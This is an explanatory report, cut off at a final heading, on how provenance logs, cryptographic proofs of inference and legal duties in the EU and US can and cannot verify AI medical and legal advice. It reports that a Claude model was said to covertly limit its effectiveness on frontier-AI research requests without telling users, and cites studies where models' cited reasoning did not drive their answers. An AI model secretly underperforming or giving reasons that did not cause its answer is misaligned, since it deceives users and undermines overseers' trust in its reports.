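# Verifiable reasoning for medical and legal AI advice: what proofs of how an answer was generated can and cannot show

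## What a verifiable recommendation would have to show

Doctors and lawyers have begun to ask for recommendations from large language models, which are computer programs that continue a piece of text. Verifiable reasoning is a set of methods that let someone outside the company running a model check which model produced an answer, from what input, under what settings and with what reasoning. Some of these methods rely on careful logging, while others use mathematical proofs that a particular model computed a particular output. The provider runs the model and produces the evidence. The verifier checks that evidence and may be a hospital, a law firm, a patient, a client, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

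Consider two answers. A hospital doctor asks for the starting dose of a blood thinner for an elderly patient whose kidneys work poorly, and the system recommends the reduced dose, citing the patient's latest blood test and the drug's prescribing information. A lawyer asks how long a dismissed employee has to bring a claim, and the system names a last day for filing, citing a statute and the date on the dismissal letter. Both answers read well. A sceptical reader who asks for proof before acting on them could want any of five things:

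1. The record is unaltered: the stored question and answer are the ones that passed through the system.
2. The stated model produced this output under the stated conditions.
3. The written reasoning, the step-by-step text that the model produces before or with its answer, is what caused the answer.
4. Sources and rules support each step.
5. The recommendation is right for this person.

People often confuse these claims, perhaps because a human expert who signs an opinion seems to vouch for all of them. For a machine, each claim needs its own evidence. Signatures and logs are evidence that the record is intact. To show which model ran, a provider needs a repeat of the computation, a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof. Experiments that change the reasoning or the facts and observe the result can test whether the reasoning caused the answer. Checking whether the sources support the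 answer requires comparing the two, and checking whether the answer is right requires expert review of the case or a study of what happened to people who followed such advice. An earlier claim on the list doesn't imply a later one. For example, the record can be intact, the model genuine and its reasoning sound, but the dose wrong because the blood test was taken before the patient's kidneys failed.

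### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, using its weights, the billions of numbers that it acquired in training. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If z_j is the score of token j, and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token j is

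p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature piles the probability onto the best-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. A page of advice takes several hundred such rounds, and every round depends on the choices before it.

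The program's choice of each token can involve chance. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise, it assigns each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as the token's probability, draws a random number in that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. Suppose the text so far ends with "start with the", and the model gives "reduced" a probability of 0.7, "standard" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. With the stretches in that order, a draw of 0.65 leads to the reduced dose and a draw of 0.85 to the standard one. Both recommendations are genuine outputs of the same model for the same patient and question.

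Computers make these draws by expanding one starting value, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat every draw. In *Sable*, a system for proving what a model computed (Solberg, 2026), the output y must equal F(W, x, r), where F is the model's computation, W the weights, x the prompt and r a seed that the server did not choose. A provider that chose the seed could try different seeds until the model gave a convenient answer, and then present that answer as the model's. To prevent this, the client supplies a fresh random value, and the seed is derived from that value, the prompt, the weights and the settings.

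In a working product, the prompt contains more than the doctor's question. It may include hidden instructions from the provider, guidelines or statutes the system has fetched, and results from tools such as a dose calculator. The full prompt, the model's weights, the sampling settings and the seed make up the generation conditions, which together determine the answer. A generation record is a stored, tamper-evident account of those conditions and the output for one answer.

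### Keeping the record unaltered

Verifying a recommendation relies mainly on two old cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. Changing "reduced" to "standard" in a stored recommendation gives it a completely different hash. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

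*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) describes logs for legal software in which every event includes the hash of the previous event and the system signs each event's hash. Anyone who edits last month's advice therefore has to rebuild and re-sign everything logged after it. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual submits to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and it has no authority as a standard.

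A log can omit embarrassing entries even if every entry it contains is genuine. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes this as integrity without completeness and proposes public, append-only logs as a remedy. The operator can also sign a false entry. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which presents a system for proving what a commercial model service ran, rejects signed receipts because the client would have to trust the same party it is trying to check. Even a complete and honest log does not show whether the answer was good, and VAP places the correctness of the AI model outside its scope.

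### Showing which model ran

A client of a hosted model receives little besides text. Song lists what the provider could be doing unseen: using a smaller model under heavy load, rounding weights to fewer digits, skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper set of hidden instructions, running less reasoning than the client paid for, or returning a stored answer to somebody else's similar question. Each saves the provider money. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if the provider swaps the model for only a fraction of requests, no single response reveals the swap. This matters for a patient, who relies on a single response.

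Providers may also have reasons other than cost to limit a model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, met protests over a safeguard in its model Fable 5. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that, according to the document released with the model, it would recognise requests to help develop frontier AI and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Anthropic gave up the secrecy, and Fortune (2026) reported that such requests would from then on fall back visibly to a less capable model. The safeguard had nothing to do with medicine or law, but a hospital could not have told from the text of an answer alone whether a similar rule applied to its questions. Providers also make honest mistakes. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged bugs that had misrouted requests.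 *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) reports that one of these bugs grew to affect 16% of the traffic of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model.

To check that a provider is using the same model, a verifier needs a fixed reference. The provider can create one by publishing a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights without revealing them, so it cannot later pass off other weights as the same model. The provider can then supply a proof of inference, which is a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced a given output from a given input.

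Such a proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour by correctly saying, again and again, whether your friend has swapped them out of your sight. The friend never learns which ball is red. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lists medical and legal decisions among its intended uses. Its proofs hide the weights and the intermediate numbers from verifiers, and can also hide the prompt from an auditor. The provider still reads the full prompt, so the proof does not make a patient's history any more private from the provider.

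The word "correct" is easy to misunderstand in this field. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to stop a dishonest party from passing off some other value as "the correct output" of a model on a query. Here, "correct" means that the model computes this output from this query. If a faithfully run model recommends a dangerous dose, that dose is still the correct output in this sense.

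### From the computation to the advice

A proof of inference can also cover the written reasoning, since that text consists of tokens like any other. It would show that the model wrote the reasoning, but not how faithful the reasoning is, meaning how well it reflects what caused the answer. The reason a model writes down may differ from the one that produced its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this in law by keeping the facts of a case fixed and replacing the relevant legal authority with an unrelated one. The seven models tested named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers. On the tasks drawn from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, however, the verdict changed when the authority did in only 30% to 76.7% of cases. An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, since the same facts may breach two articles of a convention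 or neither. Even so, a correct citation is weak evidence that the answer depended on the cited authority.

Showing that sources and rules support an answer is separate from showing what produced it. An accurate citation may have had no effect on the answer, and a step that did determine the answer may misstate the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on formally verified legal reasoning, offers a usable standard: a human reviewer should be able to inspect, at each step, which rule the system applied, to which facts and with what result. Software can do part of this inspection once someone has translated the rules and facts into a formal language. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a program that does so when it matches patients to clinical trials. Its decisions are provably correct for the formal version of the patient's record, but the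 language model that translates the record may misread it. This difference between an actual rule or fact and its formal translation is the formalisation gap. Adding a second checker may not solve this because, as *CORTEX* (2026) warns, the verifier can make the same misinterpretation as the reasoner.

Whether the recommendation is right for this person depends on facts the model may never have received. The patient may have stopped another medicine last week, or the dismissal letter may have arrived on a different day from the date written on it. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a study of tax reasoning, notes that clients commonly give contradictory information. It found that a model asked to solve a problem with a planted contradiction went straight to a confident answer, but reported the conflict when asked to check the same input. Tools can also introduce false facts, and Song lists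 the truth of tool results among the things the proof system does not protect. A legal question may also have competing answers, each supported by respectable authority. If courts disagree about whether the period runs from the date of the letter or from its delivery, the right advice may be to file by the earlier deadline and explain why. A checker that accepts only one correct date will miss this.

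An answer can also be correct when the claims about how it was generated are false. A cheap substitute model may give the correct dose, and a lawyer may get the right deadline from an answer whose log someone later altered.

### Who holds the evidence, and who needs it

Providers have a financial reason to substitute one model for another, and their trade secrets give them a reason to refuse inspection. They also keep the logs. Kamimura observes that relying on the operator's honesty is most troublesome when the operator gains from a flattering record, which is also when an audit trail matters most. The provider may be a chain of firms. Hospitals and law firms often buy from a software vendor, which may buy from a gateway, a reseller that passes requests on to several companies' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches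 at such gateways, so a vendor may unknowingly misinform its customers about the model they are using.

Professional users can mistype a weight, leave out a fact or approve an answer they have not read, and after a bad outcome they may want the record to show that only the system made a mistake. In Yamakawa's draft, the system logs a separate event whenever a lawyer approves, changes or rejects an output. The event shows that someone pressed a button, but not how closely they read the output. Lawyers also have a legitimate reason to withhold information, because their communications with clients are privileged. The draft therefore includes fields meant to let outsiders check the log without seeing privileged content.

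Patients and clients supply many of the facts. They forget some and may hold back others, such as how much they drink or what they once signed. They are the least able to check an answer, though they stand to lose the most if it is wrong.

An auditor could check on their behalf, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many auditing techniques depend on either access to a model's internal values, which hosted services do not offer, or a provider that reports truthfully. Courts would check last, perhaps years later, when the provider has retired the model and only the records remain. Ojewale and Suresh (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a ledger that would suit courts. It links technical events to approvals, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised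 it. No ledger, however, can prevent a judge from mistaking a valid signature for a sign of sound advice.

### Two opposed views

On one view, trust in high-risk advice rests on evidence of how the advice was produced. Both Internet-Drafts use the motto "Verify, Don't Trust", and *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which concerns advice on rare diseases, holds that the claim of safety rests on the audit trail, not on error prevention alone. One argument for this view, which *TRUST* (2026) makes for both medicine and law, is that flawed logic can reach a correct answer by coincidence, and checking only the answer would miss the flaw. Another is that a doctor has to prescribe before anyone knows the outcome, but the process can already be inspected. Regulators have moved some way towards this view. According to *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific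 Languages* (2026), under European and American frameworks, clinical software is now expected to be auditable as well as accurate.

The opposing view is that process evidence gives false comfort, because only outcomes matter. A flawless proof of how a model computed a dose does not help the patient if the dose is wrong, and it may do harm if a tired doctor sees the proof and stops checking. Medicine has long had a version of this argument. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports it as the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less explanation it needs. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. The medical debate is about explanations, however, and a proof of which model ran is not an explanation, so the arguments from that debate apply only partly to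 such proofs.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since thorough evaluation should happen in any case. The dichotomy is also doubtful for proofs of generation conditions, because outcome evidence comes from a study of one model in one setting. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the objection that results from a trial of a machine-learning model may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. They carry over still less to a different model that the provider has substituted under the same name without notice. A hospital that cares only about outcomes therefore still has to know whether it is using the model tested in the trial.

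## Finding out what law and professional duty require

Before a hospital or law firm pays for evidence of how an AI answer was generated, it should find out what evidence the law already requires someone to keep or hand over. As of December 2026, the European and American rules described here require logs, instructions, human review, explanations or reasonable care. None requires a cryptographic proof, and they mostly leave the technical means open.

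### Which tools count as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

Most medical software becomes high-risk through product safety law. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. According to the MDCG (2025), the group of national regulators that advises on device law, software in Class IIa or above is high-risk, while most Class I devices and those a hospital makes for its own use under an in-house exemption are not. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least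 Class IIa, and in Class III if those decisions could cause death. A product sold to recommend blood thinner doses would almost certainly be high-risk, since a wrong dose can kill.

The same question typed into a general chatbot may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. But under Article 25, anyone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. This would include a company that builds a dosing adviser on a general model.

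Other systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, including emergency patient triage and helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A private law firm's tool usually falls outside the list because lawyers act for a party and not on behalf of a court, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A program that tells a lawyer the last day for filing a claim is therefore not high-risk, but a program that helps a judge decide whether the claim arrived too late probably is. A court's website chatbot that informs visitors about deadlines is not high-risk, because it does not assist the judge. According to the Commission, adding human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, though it can help to show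 that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products, according to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act covers systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems that public authorities use. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older dosing tool that never had to meet the new requirements.

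The medical rules may change again before 2028. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would lower the risk class of some medical software, which could take it out of the high-risk category. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. The committee still wants rules on documentation and human supervision for high-risk devices. Its position is a starting point for negotiation and is not law.

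### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. A medical system's log could arguably comply without the random seed or the full prompt, so nobody could repeat the computation from it. The article also doesn't require signatures, hashes or any other protection against tampering. Draft technical standards for logs address such protection in more detail.

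Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for medical disputes. In England, for example, an injured patient normally has three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when the patient learned of it. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but have no logs to show a court if a patient sues later.

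Article 13 requires that deployers receive instructions stating the expected accuracy, the tests behind that figure, known risks, and how to interpret the output and store the logs. These instructions describe to a hospital the system that the provider tested, but they do not show that the same system produced a particular recommendation.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a doctor ten seconds to review each recommendation would hardly meet the article's purpose, even if the log were complete.

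These articles give patients and clients few direct rights. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of its main elements. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whom a triage system ranked too low could qualify, but a patient who received a wrong dose on the advice of a medical device could not, unless that device also had an Annex III use. Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the classification rules it depends on do not apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is doubtful.

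### Explaining automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also entitle a person to an explanation, whether or not the system is labelled high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed by contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. For decisions of this kind, Article 15(1)(h) also gives a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

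The EU Court of Justice explained what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

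This judgment matters for verifiable reasoning because it distinguishes an explanation from a computation. The patient could not learn from a proof of inference whether a better kidney result would have changed the dose. Written reasoning would presumably also fail to meet the words "actually applied" if something else determined the choice.

Much medical and legal advice seems to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a professional makes the final decision, but this is not certain. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. A patient might argue that a doctor who approves every recommendation draws just as strongly on the software, though a credit score differs from clinical advice. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone relying on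 it should check the current text.

### When American clinical software escapes device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
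2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The last condition is the closest American device law comes to a legal test of verifiable reasoning, because it makes the software's regulatory status depend on whether a doctor can check the grounds for its advice. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the logic or methods, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation. It also recommends telling the doctor about missing or unexpected patient data. For the blood thinner, a useful display would show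 the kidney result, its date and the dosing rule, so the doctor could notice that the blood test was a week old.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a tool that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally failed the test. In the 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such tools where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This enforcement policy does not change the statute or bind the courts.

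It is unclear how a language model can satisfy the last condition. If the model writes out its reasons and cites the prescribing information, the doctor can check whether those reasons support the dose, but not whether they caused the answer. That may be enough for the statute, which concerns the basis the software presents. A proof of which model ran would not help a provider meet the condition, because it gives the doctor no clinical grounds to review. Software that advises patients directly cannot use this exemption.

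### What lawyers must check

American lawyers owe clients the same duties of competence and supervision whichever tool they use. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body whose model rules most states have adapted, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the tool they use, but they need not become experts in the technology. Managers must set clear policies on using generative AI and make sure staff are trained. Lawyers must get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs.

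The amount of checking that competence requires depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not necessarily read each one by hand if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. A firm could reason the same way about filing deadlines, although the harm from one missed deadline would justify checking each date. Earlier tests no longer support this reasoning if the provider replaces the model without notice, so evidence of which model was used is useful to a lawyer even though no ethics rule mentions it.

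The opinion is advisory, and binding duties come from the states and individual courts. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, permits lawyers to use AI in court work without disclosing it, but holds them responsible for the result. Some federal judges have issued orders on AI, while others prefer to rely on existing rules. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI-specific standing orders, though lawyers there should expect sanctions if they cite nonexistent cases.

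### Machine output as evidence in American courts

A party may bring a system's recommendation to court for two different purposes. A patient suing a doctor may use the stored recommendation to show what the doctor saw, whether or not the advice was sound. Or a party may offer the recommendation as proof that the reduced dose was correct, which makes the system resemble an expert witness.

The main hurdle for the stored answer is authentication. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. This is a low standard, and a party can meet it by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing, usually without having to testify. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an accurate electronic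 process. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. According to the rulemakers' notes, this is usually done by comparing hash values.

These two rules come closer to cryptography than any other law discussed here, but they do not require it, since the notes allow other reliable methods. A hash can show that the copy in court matches the hospital's file, but not whether the hospital changed the file before it was hashed. Even with certification, the opposing party can still dispute the reliability of the advice.

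According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output in place of an expert currently has to show, in most cases, only that the output is relevant and authentic. A human expert's testimony, by contrast, must meet Rule 702, which requires it to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would have extended these requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the rulemakers' example was an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, which concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

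The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the proposal was too broad because it could include routine evidence such as surveillance footage. Others thought it was too narrow because it would apply only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence. Critics also feared that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts, and the Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered the problem. A reliability hearing would also probably require error rates and validation studies that vendors prefer to keep as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would not solve this problem because it does not supply an error rate.

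Rule 707 has not become law. In May 2026 the advisory committee on evidence declined to advance it, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the advisers wanted time to digest a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organise a symposium. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a judge who doubts a machine's conclusion must apply the existing rules.

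### How malpractice law judges care

Under malpractice law, evidence of how advice was produced can be valuable even if the advice was wrong. A patient who sues a doctor must generally prove that the doctor failed to take the care the law requires and that this failure caused the injury, so a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were left paralysed after receiving an anaesthetic that had been contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The court found no negligence because nobody could reasonably have known of that danger in 1947, when the operations took place.

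A generation record can help a court avoid hindsight in the same way. Suppose the recommended dose was wrong because the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples. The record could show that the doctor saw a recent result with the right patient's name on it, compared the recommendation with the prescribing information and had no reason to doubt it. This would be good evidence of reasonable care, even though the patient bled. The same kind of record would be evidence against a doctor who approved the dose two seconds after the screen warned that the blood test was out of date.

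Lawyers face a similar inquiry, but a client who lost a claim because the lawyer missed a deadline must normally also show that the claim would have had some value if filed on time. A record of the lawyer's query and checks can help show whether the lawyer was careless, but not whether the client would have won. If the software got the deadline wrong, that does not excuse the lawyer, who should have confirmed a date on which the whole case depended.

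Negligence law could one day require stronger proofs by itself, but courts give great weight to what other professionals do, and few hospitals, if any, now demand a proof of inference. Custom is not always decisive, however. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a younger patient a simple, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. The decision remains unusual in medicine. A patient who wanted to extend its reasoning to cryptographic proofs would need to show that they were cheap and that their absence caused the injury. Causation would be difficult to show if the genuine model would have recommended the same wrong dose.

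Product liability may put more pressure on providers to keep records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The maker can rebut that presumption, but this will be harder without usable records. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it could help the patient with the wrong dose but not the employee whose lawyer missed a deadline.

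### The duties set against the five claims

The table compares each duty with the five claims a sceptical reader might want shown. A dash means the duty does not directly address that claim.

| Duty | Record unaltered | Stated model ran | Reasoning caused the answer | Sources and rules support it | Right for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs (Articles 12, 19, 26) | Logs must exist; no seal required | Only if the log captures it | – | – | – |
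| AI Act, information (Article 13) | – | Describes the tested system | – | Help with interpreting output | General accuracy only |
| AI Act, oversight (Article 14) | – | – | – | Overseer can interpret output | Overseer can override it |
| AI Act, explanation (Article 86) | – | – | System's role in the decision | Main elements of the decision | – |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | – | – | Principles actually applied | – | Human review; right to contest |
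| US test for clinical software | – | – | – | Doctor can review the basis | Left to the doctor |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | – | – | – | Checking suited to tool and task | Lawyer stays responsible |
| Evidence Rules 901 and 902(13) | Low threshold; certificate may do | Only if the party claims it | – | – | – |
| Evidence Rule 902(14) | Copy matches the source file | – | – | – | – |
| Evidence Rule 702 (human experts) | – | – | – | Reliable method and sufficient facts | Method reliably applied to the case |
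| Malpractice law | Helps prove what happened | Relevant if a switch caused harm | Rarely decisive | Evidence of reasonable care | Error alone is not negligence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Court can order disclosure | Court can order disclosure | – | – | Maker liable if a defect caused injury |

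## Recording the conditions under which an answer was generated

The law mostly lets providers decide what a log contains, so anyone who builds or buys an advice system has to decide what it should record. A useful test is whether someone who wasn't involved, given the right model, could repeat the answer from the generation record alone, and then see what people did with that answer.

### What belongs in the record

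| Field | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model: commitment to the weights, software version, numerical precision | Whether the model that passed the hospital's tests gave this answer |
| System instructions | Whether a hidden rule, such as a preference for one manufacturer's drug, shaped the answer |
| User's input, including earlier messages | Whether the doctor mistyped the patient's weight or the model misread it |
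| Retrieved passages, with version and date | Whether the system relied on outdated prescribing information or a repealed statute |
| Tool requests and results | Whether the dose calculator or the model made the mistake |
| Sampling settings and seed | Whether a different answer on a repeat run points to tampering or only to chance |
| Output, including written reasoning | What the system recommended, and on what stated grounds |
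| Human edits and approvals | Whether the system or the doctor chose the dose in the patient's notes |
| Time and request number | Whether the answer came before the new blood test, and whether other requests are missing |

The record should contain the text that reached the model, which can differ from the text on the user's screen. Many systems drop the oldest messages once a conversation exceeds a length limit. If a doctor mentioned a stomach bleed early in a long conversation and the software later dropped that message, a copy of the whole conversation would wrongly suggest that the model had received the message but failed to account for it. The record should also contain any passage the model was given from a drug's prescribing information, or a hash of the passage and a copy in an archive. A web link is not enough, because the manufacturer may revise the page.

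All of these fields still rest on the provider's word, and sealing a false record only preserves the falsehood.

### Sealing the record

The legal draft by Yamakawa describes the usual way to seal records:

1. The software writes the record in a standard form with the fields in a fixed order, since the same content in a different order would have a different hash.
2. It adds the hash of the previous record and hashes the result. If E_n is the content of record n and H is the hash function, then h_n = H(E_n, h_{n−1}).
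3. It signs h_n with the system's secret key.
4. It combines the hashes of a batch of records in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
5. It sends the root to an outside party. This may be a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time, or a public log that accepts new entries but allows no deletions. This step is called anchoring.

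An auditor recomputes every hash, checks that each record contains the hash of the one before, verifies the signatures and compares the root with the anchored copy. Suppose someone changes "reduced" to "standard" in record 500 of 1,000. The recomputed hash no longer matches h_500. If they replace h_500 too, the old signature fails and record 501 still contains the old value. Someone without the signing key cannot produce valid new signatures, but the provider has the key and can rebuild and re-sign records 500 to 1,000. The altered chain then passes every check except the comparison with the anchored root, because the provider cannot alter the copy that the outside party holds.

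The tree also lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. For a batch of 1,000, the provider gives the auditor the record and at most ten hashes, from which the auditor recomputes the root. Kamimura's general framework adds a consistency proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's without removing or changing any of its records.

However, a timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time, so the provider can still rewrite anything it has not yet anchored. If a patient bleeds at noon and the provider anchors at midnight, it has twelve hours to alter the record. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) suggests anchoring high-stakes events one by one and batching routine ones, which makes anchoring 10 to 100 times cheaper. The hospital can also protect itself by storing the signed hash as soon as each answer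 arrives. If the provider later produces a different record for that request, the record will not match the hash the provider signed.

### What the Internet-Drafts specify

Kamimura's draft sets out general requirements and defines no file formats. Yamakawa's is far more detailed, and its legal profile has three levels:

| Requirement | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain and signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
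| Anchoring with an outside party | No | Daily | Hourly |
| Completeness rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warning before a user exports unreviewed output | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Content of questions and answers | Hashes only | Recoverable for a time, then hashes only | Full text at first, then as for Silver |
| Minimum retention | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |

Under the completeness rule, every logged request must have exactly one logged outcome, so that

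requests = responses + refusals + errors

The rule applies separately to legal consultation, document drafting and fact-checking. If a request has no outcome after a grace period, normally 60 seconds, the auditor should treat it as a violation. This catches a provider that deletes an embarrassing answer but leaves the request in the log, but not one that never logs the request, because the request and its outcome are then both missing and the totals still match. Yamakawa acknowledges that an insider could suppress events before anchoring them, or invent an error to replace a real answer. The draft suggests comparing the log with other records, such as web server logs, which helps only if the insider does not control those too.

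The profile also measures coverage, the share of responses that a lawyer has approved, changed or rejected. Yamakawa rates anything below 30% as critical. At Silver and above, the system should flag any approval made within 10 seconds of the output. Firms can choose a stricter setting that blocks the export of documents such as court filings until a lawyer has approved them, though a lawyer can override the block by giving a reason. Yamakawa concedes that lawyers can wait out the 10 seconds or copy the text from a screenshot.

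The draft is less useful for repeating a computation. Its common format has places for the actor, input, context, action and outcome, but lets each domain decide what they contain. The format does not require a seed. At Bronze level, the profile provides only for hashes of the text, so no one could rerun the question from the log alone.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted neither draft, and its document page lists Yamakawa's as expired and archived since September 2026. Kamimura's expires in January 2027. The drafts do not independently support each other, because both authors list the VeritasChain Standards Organization as an affiliation. The last version of Yamakawa's draft lists one implementation, a product of Yamakawa's own company. It met the Bronze level and had some experimental Silver features, but it had no outside anchoring, the one protection against a provider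 rewriting its own log. A medical profile exists only as a reserved name. A vendor that advertises compliance with these drafts should therefore have to say which version and level it complies with, and who checked.

### One design with measurements and one without

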